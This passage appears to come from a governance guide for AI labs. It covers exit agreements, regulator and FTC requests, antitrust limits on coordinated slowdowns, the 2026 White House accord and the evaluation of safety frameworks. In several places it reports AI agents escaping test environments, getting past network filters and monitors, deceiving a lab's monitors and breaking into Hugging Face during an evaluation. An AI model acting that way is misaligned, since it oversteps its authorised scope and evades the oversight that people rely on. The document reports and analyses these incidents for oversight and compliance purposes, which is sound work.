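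Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that granted this power and bore the signatures of Altman and Kwon, who had been OpenAI's general counsel before he became its chief strategy officer. Either the lawyers had failed to explain the documents' effect to the two men, or the men had signed knowing what it was, which would be a much more serious problem than poor drafting.

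Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that other OpenAI agreements required staff to seek permission before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports, and in October it published a policy on raising concerns.

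SB 53 would now prohibit part of the old arrangement, because a contract can't stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general. It doesn't expressly prohibit a ban on public criticism. Heron's legal head should therefore put something like this in the exit agreement:

> You keep your vested equity whether or not you sign this agreement. You may criticise the company and tell anyone what this agreement says. You must keep the items in Schedule 1 confidential, but you may give them to an authority to report a concern without telling us.

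Schedule 1 might list model weights, unfixed security flaws and customers' data. If it listed "all non-public information", a former employee could criticise the company but would have to leave out the evidence.

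## Dealing with regulators and competitors

The outside contacts that DeepSeek wanted its legal head to lead fall into four kinds, each with its own rules.

| Contact | Example | Can the lab refuse? | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filing | Chinese registration, EU model reports | No, if it wants to offer the model | A calendar and a named person for each deadline |
| Voluntary testing | Tests by a public institute before release | Yes | Access to the right version of the model, on written terms |
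| Compulsory request | A subpoena or a formal request for information | Only by challenging it | Preserved records and complete, accurate answers |
| Lobbying | Comments on a bill | Yes, since nobody has to lobby | Honest arguments, and registration where the law requires it |

A lobbyist can present the lab's best case and leave the rest to its opponents, but doing the same in reply to an investigator may break the law. The same official can switch between policy discussion and investigation in a single phone call, so the legal head should ask whether a question is a formal request and record the answer in the lab's log.

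### Testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models by agreement, and neither can force a lab to hand one over. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The commentator aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, counts more than 40 government evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another voluntary scheme for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

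Until recently, the European Commission relied on AI labs' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, although UK AISI had already tested the model. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation. It is also building secure environments to run its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

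China's nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies launched in 2025. It isn't clear whether the association has testing agreements with individual labs. The test that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI was a private arrangement.

A lab that publishes weights can't choose who tests them. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It didn't need DeepSeek's agreement because anyone could download the models.

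If there is an agreement, the legal head should settle which version of the model the institute gets, which safeguards are turned off, how quickly the institute will report a dangerous finding, what it can publish, and whether it can pass results to an enforcement agency. The press office should also know that taking part in a test doesn't mean the model passed.

### The Commission and the FTC start asking

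The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Most of the requests were about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq, though Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presented them as a response to that summer's incidents. The news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission hasn't named any of them.

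On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents they had had, which models had caused them, and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

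In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation in the summer, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported its confirmation on September 30. About two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists what the agency wanted, including documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to question top executives and send demands to other companies. Most of these details come from one unnamed source quoted by Axios.

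The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies knew with what they told customers. The agency doesn't need an AI-specific law for this, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

Neither set of requests is a finding of wrongdoing. If the Commission isn't satisfied with an answer, it can evaluate the model itself or open a formal investigation.

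### Answering a compulsory request

In November 2027, a month after the Heron 3 incident, the Commission asks Heron's lab how often its agents left a test environment that year and which cases affected Europe. The lab's website mentions one incident. The security team's log has 14 entries because it includes attempts that the controls blocked. Three agents got out, and one reached the Dutch electricity company.

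The lab could defend an answer of three or 14, depending on what "left" means, and someone who had read only the website would answer one. The legal head asks the AI Office which meaning it intends and confirms the reply in writing. If the deadline arrives first, the lab gives all the figures and explains them. A request under Article 91 of the AI Act must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, which helps the legal head notice a question that goes too far. At the FTC, a company that disputes the scope of a demand generally has to meet the agency's staff within 14 days, and has 20 days to petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it.

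On the day an investigator's request arrives, the legal head preserves records as after an incident, and also preserves messages on personal phones. Agent logs matter most. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs, so asking staff what they remembered would not have been enough. Outside evaluators and cloud companies may also hold copies, which the investigator can request from them.

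The Commission can fine the lab for an incomplete answer as well as a misleading one, even if an outside law firm sends the reply. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Heron's lab should write that it searched its logs from January to October and found three escapes, but has not yet searched one research team's logs. An engineer who knows the logs should check that sentence before the reply is sent.

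**Confidentiality.** The legal head marks trade secrets and unfixed security flaws as confidential and asks how the authority will store them. A description of how an agent got past the monitors would help an attacker, so it shouldn't go by ordinary email. The FTC can share even documents marked confidential with other law enforcement bodies, and it can't withhold them from Congress. A Hangzhou lab should apply at once for any Chinese approval it needs to send the Commission its data.

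The legal head checks that the draft is consistent with the system card, the incident reports and anything the lab has told investors or other governments. Investigators can make the same comparison. When the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about AI investments in January 2024, it asked for whatever they had given to any other government, including foreign ones, in related inquiries. Answers can legitimately differ, since California and the EU define incidents differently, but the lab should explain the difference. If an earlier statement was wrong, the lab should correct it with everyone who received it, which for Heron's lab includes changing its website.

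### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that labs first let independent evaluators work inside them and then coordinate the pace of development. As a third step, governments would cooperate globally. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed the same day.

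Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

American competition law also treats a lab's own decision to delay differently from an agreement with a rival to delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less. Heron's lab can delay Heron 4 for a year for any reason. But if it and a rival promise each other to delay, both may have broken the law. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

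The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay on the same day is fairly weak evidence of one, but a post like "we'll pause if they do" would be stronger. The legal head should read such posts before they go out.

#### Sharing safety information

Heron's lab can tell a rival how an agent disguised its files as test output, what pattern this left in the logs, and how to detect it. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI. The lab's warning shouldn't mention that Heron 4 will be ready in March or what it can do, since the rival could use that to plan its own launch.

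#### Agreeing on a common standard

Labs could also agree on how to test identity checks and on a maximum failure rate. This is riskier, because a lab that helps set the maximum can choose one that a competitor will exceed. Letting outsiders take part, publishing the evidence for the maximum, and leaving each lab to decide for itself when to release all lower the risk.

The standard should be a minimum. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust better than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology to do so. Labs would be doing much the same if they agreed to stop at a 2% failure rate when some of them could manage 1%.

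#### Agreeing to delay products

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output. He would defend it under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. This seems plausible for a narrow agreement. If four labs were jointly testing a fix for a flaw in all their models, a promise to hold back those models during the two weeks of testing would serve the project. A general promise to slow down would be harder to defend this way because it serves no obvious joint project.

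The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* is a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown by labs. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety. Supporters of a slowdown would have to show that their case is different, but their main argument, that competition makes labs careless, is similar to the society's.

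Competition laws in other jurisdictions pose similar obstacles. EU law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly covers agreements that restrict the development of new technology or products, though both allow some exceptions.

### No exemption so far

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have received one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

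There is little official guidance either. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in September.

A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the lab's plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the department relaunched these letters on July 8 and withdrew one from 1987 four weeks later. A letter doesn't stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing, though a court may find it persuasive.

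The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research projects from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh a project's benefits against its harms, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses if the participants notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is not enough for a pacing agreement.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether safety cooperation needed special treatment. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its anonymous experts were not obviously defending the labs, and one pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

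Guidance is probably the better choice for sharing information and setting standards, since the agencies can revise it as they learn. Guidance would help much less with a real slowdown. If governments think one is necessary, they could require it by law, and the labs would then be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders were among those who attended without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Each signatory agreed to have:

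- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes the problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor and no testing method. It isn't legally enforceable either, though Trump called it "morally binding".

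Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. It told companies that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not a choice, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but the statement included no penalty or procedure. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton was still only considering mandatory reporting on October 17. A legal head should treat the statement as a request from a government that can apply pressure in other ways.

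On December 3, the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't make the standards stricter, because each company apparently writes its own.

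The accord could still have legal effects. If a signatory falsely advertised that it complied, the FTC might call the claim deceptive. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), so he would know the promises well. A lab could also make the promises binding by copying the accord into its framework under California's SB 53.

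The accord doesn't protect the signatories' meetings from competition law. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tolerated it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Its members would need the same precautions as any other group of competitors, such as a written agenda and a lawyer present.

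Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents. Neither creates new duties for labs, but what a lab tells its own government about an incident might now reach the other government. The legal head should ask whether this could happen before sending details of an unfixed flaw.

### Lobbying on a law and certifying compliance with it

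Suppose that in spring 2027 Heron's legal head asks New York legislators to limit "critical safety incident" to cases in which someone gets hurt, arguing that deception by a model does no harm in practice. In October, the Heron 3 agent deceives the lab's monitors. The legal head has to decide whether to report it under the existing law, and a report would be evidence against their argument. Even if they decide honestly, New York regulators would have good reason to wonder whether the lobbying had influenced the decision.

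The conflict can also affect the lobbying. Someone who has certified that the lab complies has a motive to tell legislators that the law is working well.

One argument for letting the person who certifies compliance also lobby legislators is that they know which clauses cause pointless work and which help catch real problems. Legislators rarely hear this from anyone else. The lab can keep most of this benefit by having the certifier give facts to the policy team and leave the lobbying to others.

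At a large lab, the policy team would lobby, and a compliance officer who reports to the board's audit committee would certify compliance. The policy team wouldn't edit the legal memo on what the law requires, and the compliance officer's bonus wouldn't depend on whether a bill passed. The compliance officer would also check factual claims about the lab before the policy team used them. If the lab publicly argued for a narrower reading of the law than the memo's, it would keep following the memo until the law changed.

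A lab with 300 people may have only one lawyer who understands the subject. If so, it should either pay an outside firm to certify compliance or have the chief executive do the lobbying, with the legal head present only to answer questions of fact. The second option is cheaper, but the legal head still reports to the person making the argument. Either way, the legal head should track the hours they spend on lobbying. Under American federal law, an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their time on lobbying over three months counts as a lobbyist, and the lab may have to register.

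## Judging whether a framework is followed

A compliance officer who certifies that Heron's lab followed its framework in 2027 shows only that the lab kept its promises. The promises may have been weak, and keeping them may not have made Heron any safer. A board member, auditor or outsider should therefore judge separately how well the framework was designed, whether the lab followed it, and how it affected risk.

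| Question | Evidence that helps | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | The text, compared with risk management standards and other labs' frameworks | A clean compliance record |
| Is it obeyed? | Dated records of tests, approvals and releases, read by someone who can see all of them | A high score for the published text |
| Does it reduce risk? | Safeguard tests, near misses and incident rates, ideally from before and after a rule took effect | A year without a disaster |

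Checking whether a lab follows its framework usually requires access to the lab's records, though anyone can judge the framework's design from the published text. The lab itself may not know how much the framework reduces risk.

### Scoring the design

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using a company survey and public evidence up to June 3. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

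| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

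The overall grades are less useful for judging a framework because they also cover matters such as watermarks and military contracts. Two indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can gain marks by cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its side of a policy debate. The grades can also make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have been enough to keep the C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

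DeepSeek's F for frameworks is out of date. It had no published framework in June, and released its policy summary six months later.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined only the frameworks, but in much more detail. They scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

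One group of criteria covers whether the lab has stated how much risk it will accept and translated that into paired measurements. For Heron, these would be the share of cyber challenges it solves and the share of attempts that get past its identity checks. If the first reaches 50%, the second has to be below 2%. The lab should also explain why 2% keeps the risk acceptable. Most frameworks fail at this step, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk.

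The study also calculated what a lab would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where a legal head can also do the most. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal audit doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

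A low score doesn't necessarily mean a lab is careless. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is young, that their scoring is partly subjective, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The ideal they measured against also came from a framework that some of them had proposed. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the text that scored highest is no longer in force.

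Both ratings put Anthropic first, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two probably share assumptions about what a good framework contains. The index's four indicators for frameworks have nearly the same names as the study's four parts.

### What the 3.6% figure counts

Outsiders also need published test results, and Chinese labs publish few. SemiAnalysis put the share of Chinese model releases with published safety tests at 3.6%, a figure that spread through a Reuters report in October 2026. According to the Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the count covers releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and only nine of the 857 models had results available by launch.

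SemiAnalysis counted specific findings about a named model, such as how well it resisted jailbreaks, and ignored general statements that a company had tested it. It also didn't apply a main model's results to other sizes and versions, according to Arab48. If Egret's lab released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough report on the largest, the lab would score one out of eight, even though readers would know a fair amount about the whole family. The sample also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, two years before any lab had a framework.

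The report gave no comparable figure for American labs, and SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies' safety by their percentages. The figure therefore shows how little outsiders can check, but not that Chinese labs test less than American ones. The report also found, more relevantly for frameworks, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

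Outside testing hasn't filled the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, ran on 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, so readers can't tell which lab needs to fix what.

### Checking obedience

An auditor should start with the deployment system's log, because a model that skipped the release procedure may have no release file. Suppose Heron's lab put 14 model versions into service in 2027 and has 11 release files, all in order. An auditor who samples only the files will find nothing wrong. The log will also show the three versions without files, which engineers classed as minor updates, and the auditor can then ask who decided that and whether the framework allowed it.

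For each release in the sample, the auditor then compares the dates when testing ended, when each person approved it, and when customers got access. If the model launched on Monday and the head of security signed on Tuesday, the lab broke its rule even if the model was safe.

Outsiders can see the launch date and the system card but little in between. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that the public depends on a private company "grading its own homework", though it didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

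#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The most important alleged breach so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days of its release in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. The safeguards in question were against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities.

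OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone on long tasks. OpenAI's tests suggested the model lacked this autonomy. The company conceded the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project doubted the tests because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

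The point about timing is more convincing. A lab that interprets an unclear rule after finishing a model has an incentive to choose the reading that permits the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the rule, because that depends on what its wording meant and on how well short tests can measure long-range autonomy. A memo dated before the launch that gave the interpretation and the evidence for it would have addressed much of the complaint.

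California's attorney general told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no official finding on the complaint appeared to be public. It isn't clear whether the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI covers this release.

#### Late and missing reports

An earlier dispute was also about the meaning of a word. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It called the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared on April 16, and critics complained that it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its commitments from the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping them.

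In the Seoul commitments, companies promised transparency but set no deadline for publishing a model card, so Google could argue that it hadn't broken them. But people could use the model for three weeks before they could read about its safety, and labeling it experimental didn't make it less capable. In California, that label alone would no longer excuse a late report.

DeepSeek's lack of documented safety testing has also drawn criticism, for example in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But DeepSeek hadn't promised to publish such tests. Its policy now promises an explanation in each model card, so omitting one would be a breach.

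### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A lab can keep a perfect compliance record by changing a rule before having to follow it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that pledge and kept duties to delay only in certain competitive situations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. Anthropic argued that a careful lab that paused alone would let the least careful labs set the pace and lose its own ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also found that evaluations often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned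 for higher levels.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this kind of change a "moving goalpost" and wanted Anthropic to reverse it. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

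Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one lab would do little to reduce the danger from the others. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the lab keeps it when pausing would hurt the lab. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change and giving reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some labs' revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, so outsiders have to guess at the reasons.

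The deleted clause might soon have mattered, because in November Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for automated research similar to one in the May 2025 policy. It is hard to tell whether the old rules would have required a pause. Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run by two months without the pledge, which supports its claim that it can still slow down voluntarily, but it could also have cancelled that delay without breaking a promise.

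Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since endorsed the option of a pause that many labs would join. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals don't specify what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

An auditor should judge compliance against the version of the framework in force when each decision was made, and separately check whether any revision loosened a rule that was about to apply.

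### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its rules if rivals relaxed theirs, but in 2026 it stopped more work than any other lab is known to have stopped. The dates come from OpenAI's posts and from reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What came before | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | Early signs that Astra might be Critical in cyber | Probably, since Critical models need safeguards during development |
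| Announced August 18 | Training aimed at deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and the concerns about Astra | Partly, perhaps |
| By September 25 | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot | No clause clearly did |
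| Reported September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Possibly, under the rules on misaligned behaviour |

The Associated Press linked the September pause to the summer's incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites, so even the pause's immediate cause is disputed.

OpenAI's framework had been in force since April 2025. OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environments by late May 2026, and the company resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, days before the Hugging Face attack. The framework alone therefore didn't produce a pause when the warning signs were weak. An attack on another company, followed by a police complaint and then a Senate inquiry, would probably have made OpenAI stop some work even without a framework.

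The framework probably had the most influence on August 7, because OpenAI's restrictions on Astra matched what the framework required for Critical models. The shelved release is the best example of a lab acting on a test before harm occurred, but it is harder to explain, because the incidents would have made OpenAI's tests that September unusually thorough and its directors unusually willing to listen.

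刘 reports that OpenAI's November account describes the pause in internal training as a way to meet its safety standards. This may be accurate, but OpenAI wrote some of those standards after the attack, so the explanation doesn't show whether the framework or the attack led to the pause. The Safety Advisory Group's minutes could show which it was. If the group recommended the August pause by citing the Critical rules before the company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, the framework deserves more of the credit.

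### Does it reduce risk?

The absence of disasters is very weak evidence that a framework works. Suppose Heron's framework cuts the annual chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a region from 0.5% to 0.25%. The chance of ten years with no such attack is then about 97.5%, compared with about 95% without the framework. These percentages are so close that ten years without an attack would hardly help distinguish a framework that halved the risk from one that did nothing.

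Frequent failures are more informative than rare ones. Testers got past Heron 2's identity check in 9 of 200 attempts (4.5%). This exceeded the framework's 2% limit, so the lab kept the feature offline. After repairs, testers succeeded in 3 of 200 attempts (1.5%). The limit clearly led to the repairs, but with so few attempts, luck could explain some of the improvement. The lab also still has to estimate how many real attacks a better identity check prevents.

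Ratings of companies don't show whether a lab follows its framework either. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad evaluations, on evidence collected until June 3. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those evaluations. One incident doesn't prove the ranking wrong, and a lab that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong. But a director shouldn't treat a good grade as a forecast. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

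Comparisons between labs can at most suggest that frameworks help. *Red Lines*, an American policy report, states that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. The leading American labs had published frameworks before DeepSeek did, which is consistent with frameworks helping. But those labs also had more money and larger safety teams, and might have trained their models to resist such instructions without a framework.

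Trends over time also don't establish whether frameworks made a difference. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control stagnated. Frameworks are also more specific about misuse, and Stelling and colleagues found that most offered only research directions for loss of control. The more specific rules may have led to the improvement, but it's at least as likely that filters against misuse are easier to build, which would explain both the more specific rules and the better results.

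A lab could learn more by recording every decision that each rule changed. After two years, Heron's lab might find that its cyber threshold had delayed three releases and led to eleven repairs, while its manipulation threshold had changed nothing. The manipulation threshold may be too high, or the danger may not have arrived yet, but the directors would at least know which rule to examine.

### Five checks on two frameworks

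In an hour, a board member can check for five things: a testable duty, a named person or body that decides, a check by outsiders, a record of exceptions, and a consequence for breaking the rule. The table applies these criteria to DeepSeek's summary, as press accounts describe it, and to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Check | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testable duty | Partly. It withholds L3 weights unless a safety margin exists, but reports mention no minimum size | Partly. Risk reports are due every three to six months, but a "significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard is hard to test |
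| Named decider | Partly. The ethics committee approves L2 and L3 weights; reports name nobody for online services | Yes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside check | Weak. Outside experts join only when invited | Partly. Public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Record of exceptions | None reported. Records of safety margins stay inside the company | Partly. It promises to report noteworthy deviations from the practices in its risk reports |
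| Consequence of breach | None reported | No stated penalty, though California's law might supply one |

Anthropic's policy does better on most of these, as expected, since it is on its third major version and its full text is public. DeepSeek's internal policy may contain an exceptions procedure that the summary leaves out. Yicai Global reports that the written records for L3 models must be traceable, which would help an outside auditor if DeepSeek allowed one.

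Neither lab appears to have adequate consequences for breaching its framework. Although a company can't use its own framework to fine itself, it can use it to set penalties for the people responsible for a breach. Heron's lab could suspend the next release until the board has reviewed the breach and published a short account of it. It could also count the breach against the chief executive's bonus.

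DeepSeek's policy was only days old in early December, so nobody could yet say whether the company follows it. 刘 notes that the hard cases will come when safety conflicts with commercial interests. But outsiders can test part of DeepSeek's rule themselves, which few other rules allow. When DeepSeek next publishes weights, anyone with the skill and computing power can run a cyber evaluation on them and compare the result with those of the leading closed models. If the model matches them, DeepSeek should have classified it as L3, and its committee should have approved the release on the basis of a recorded safety margin. Outsiders couldn't see that record, but they would know to ask for it.
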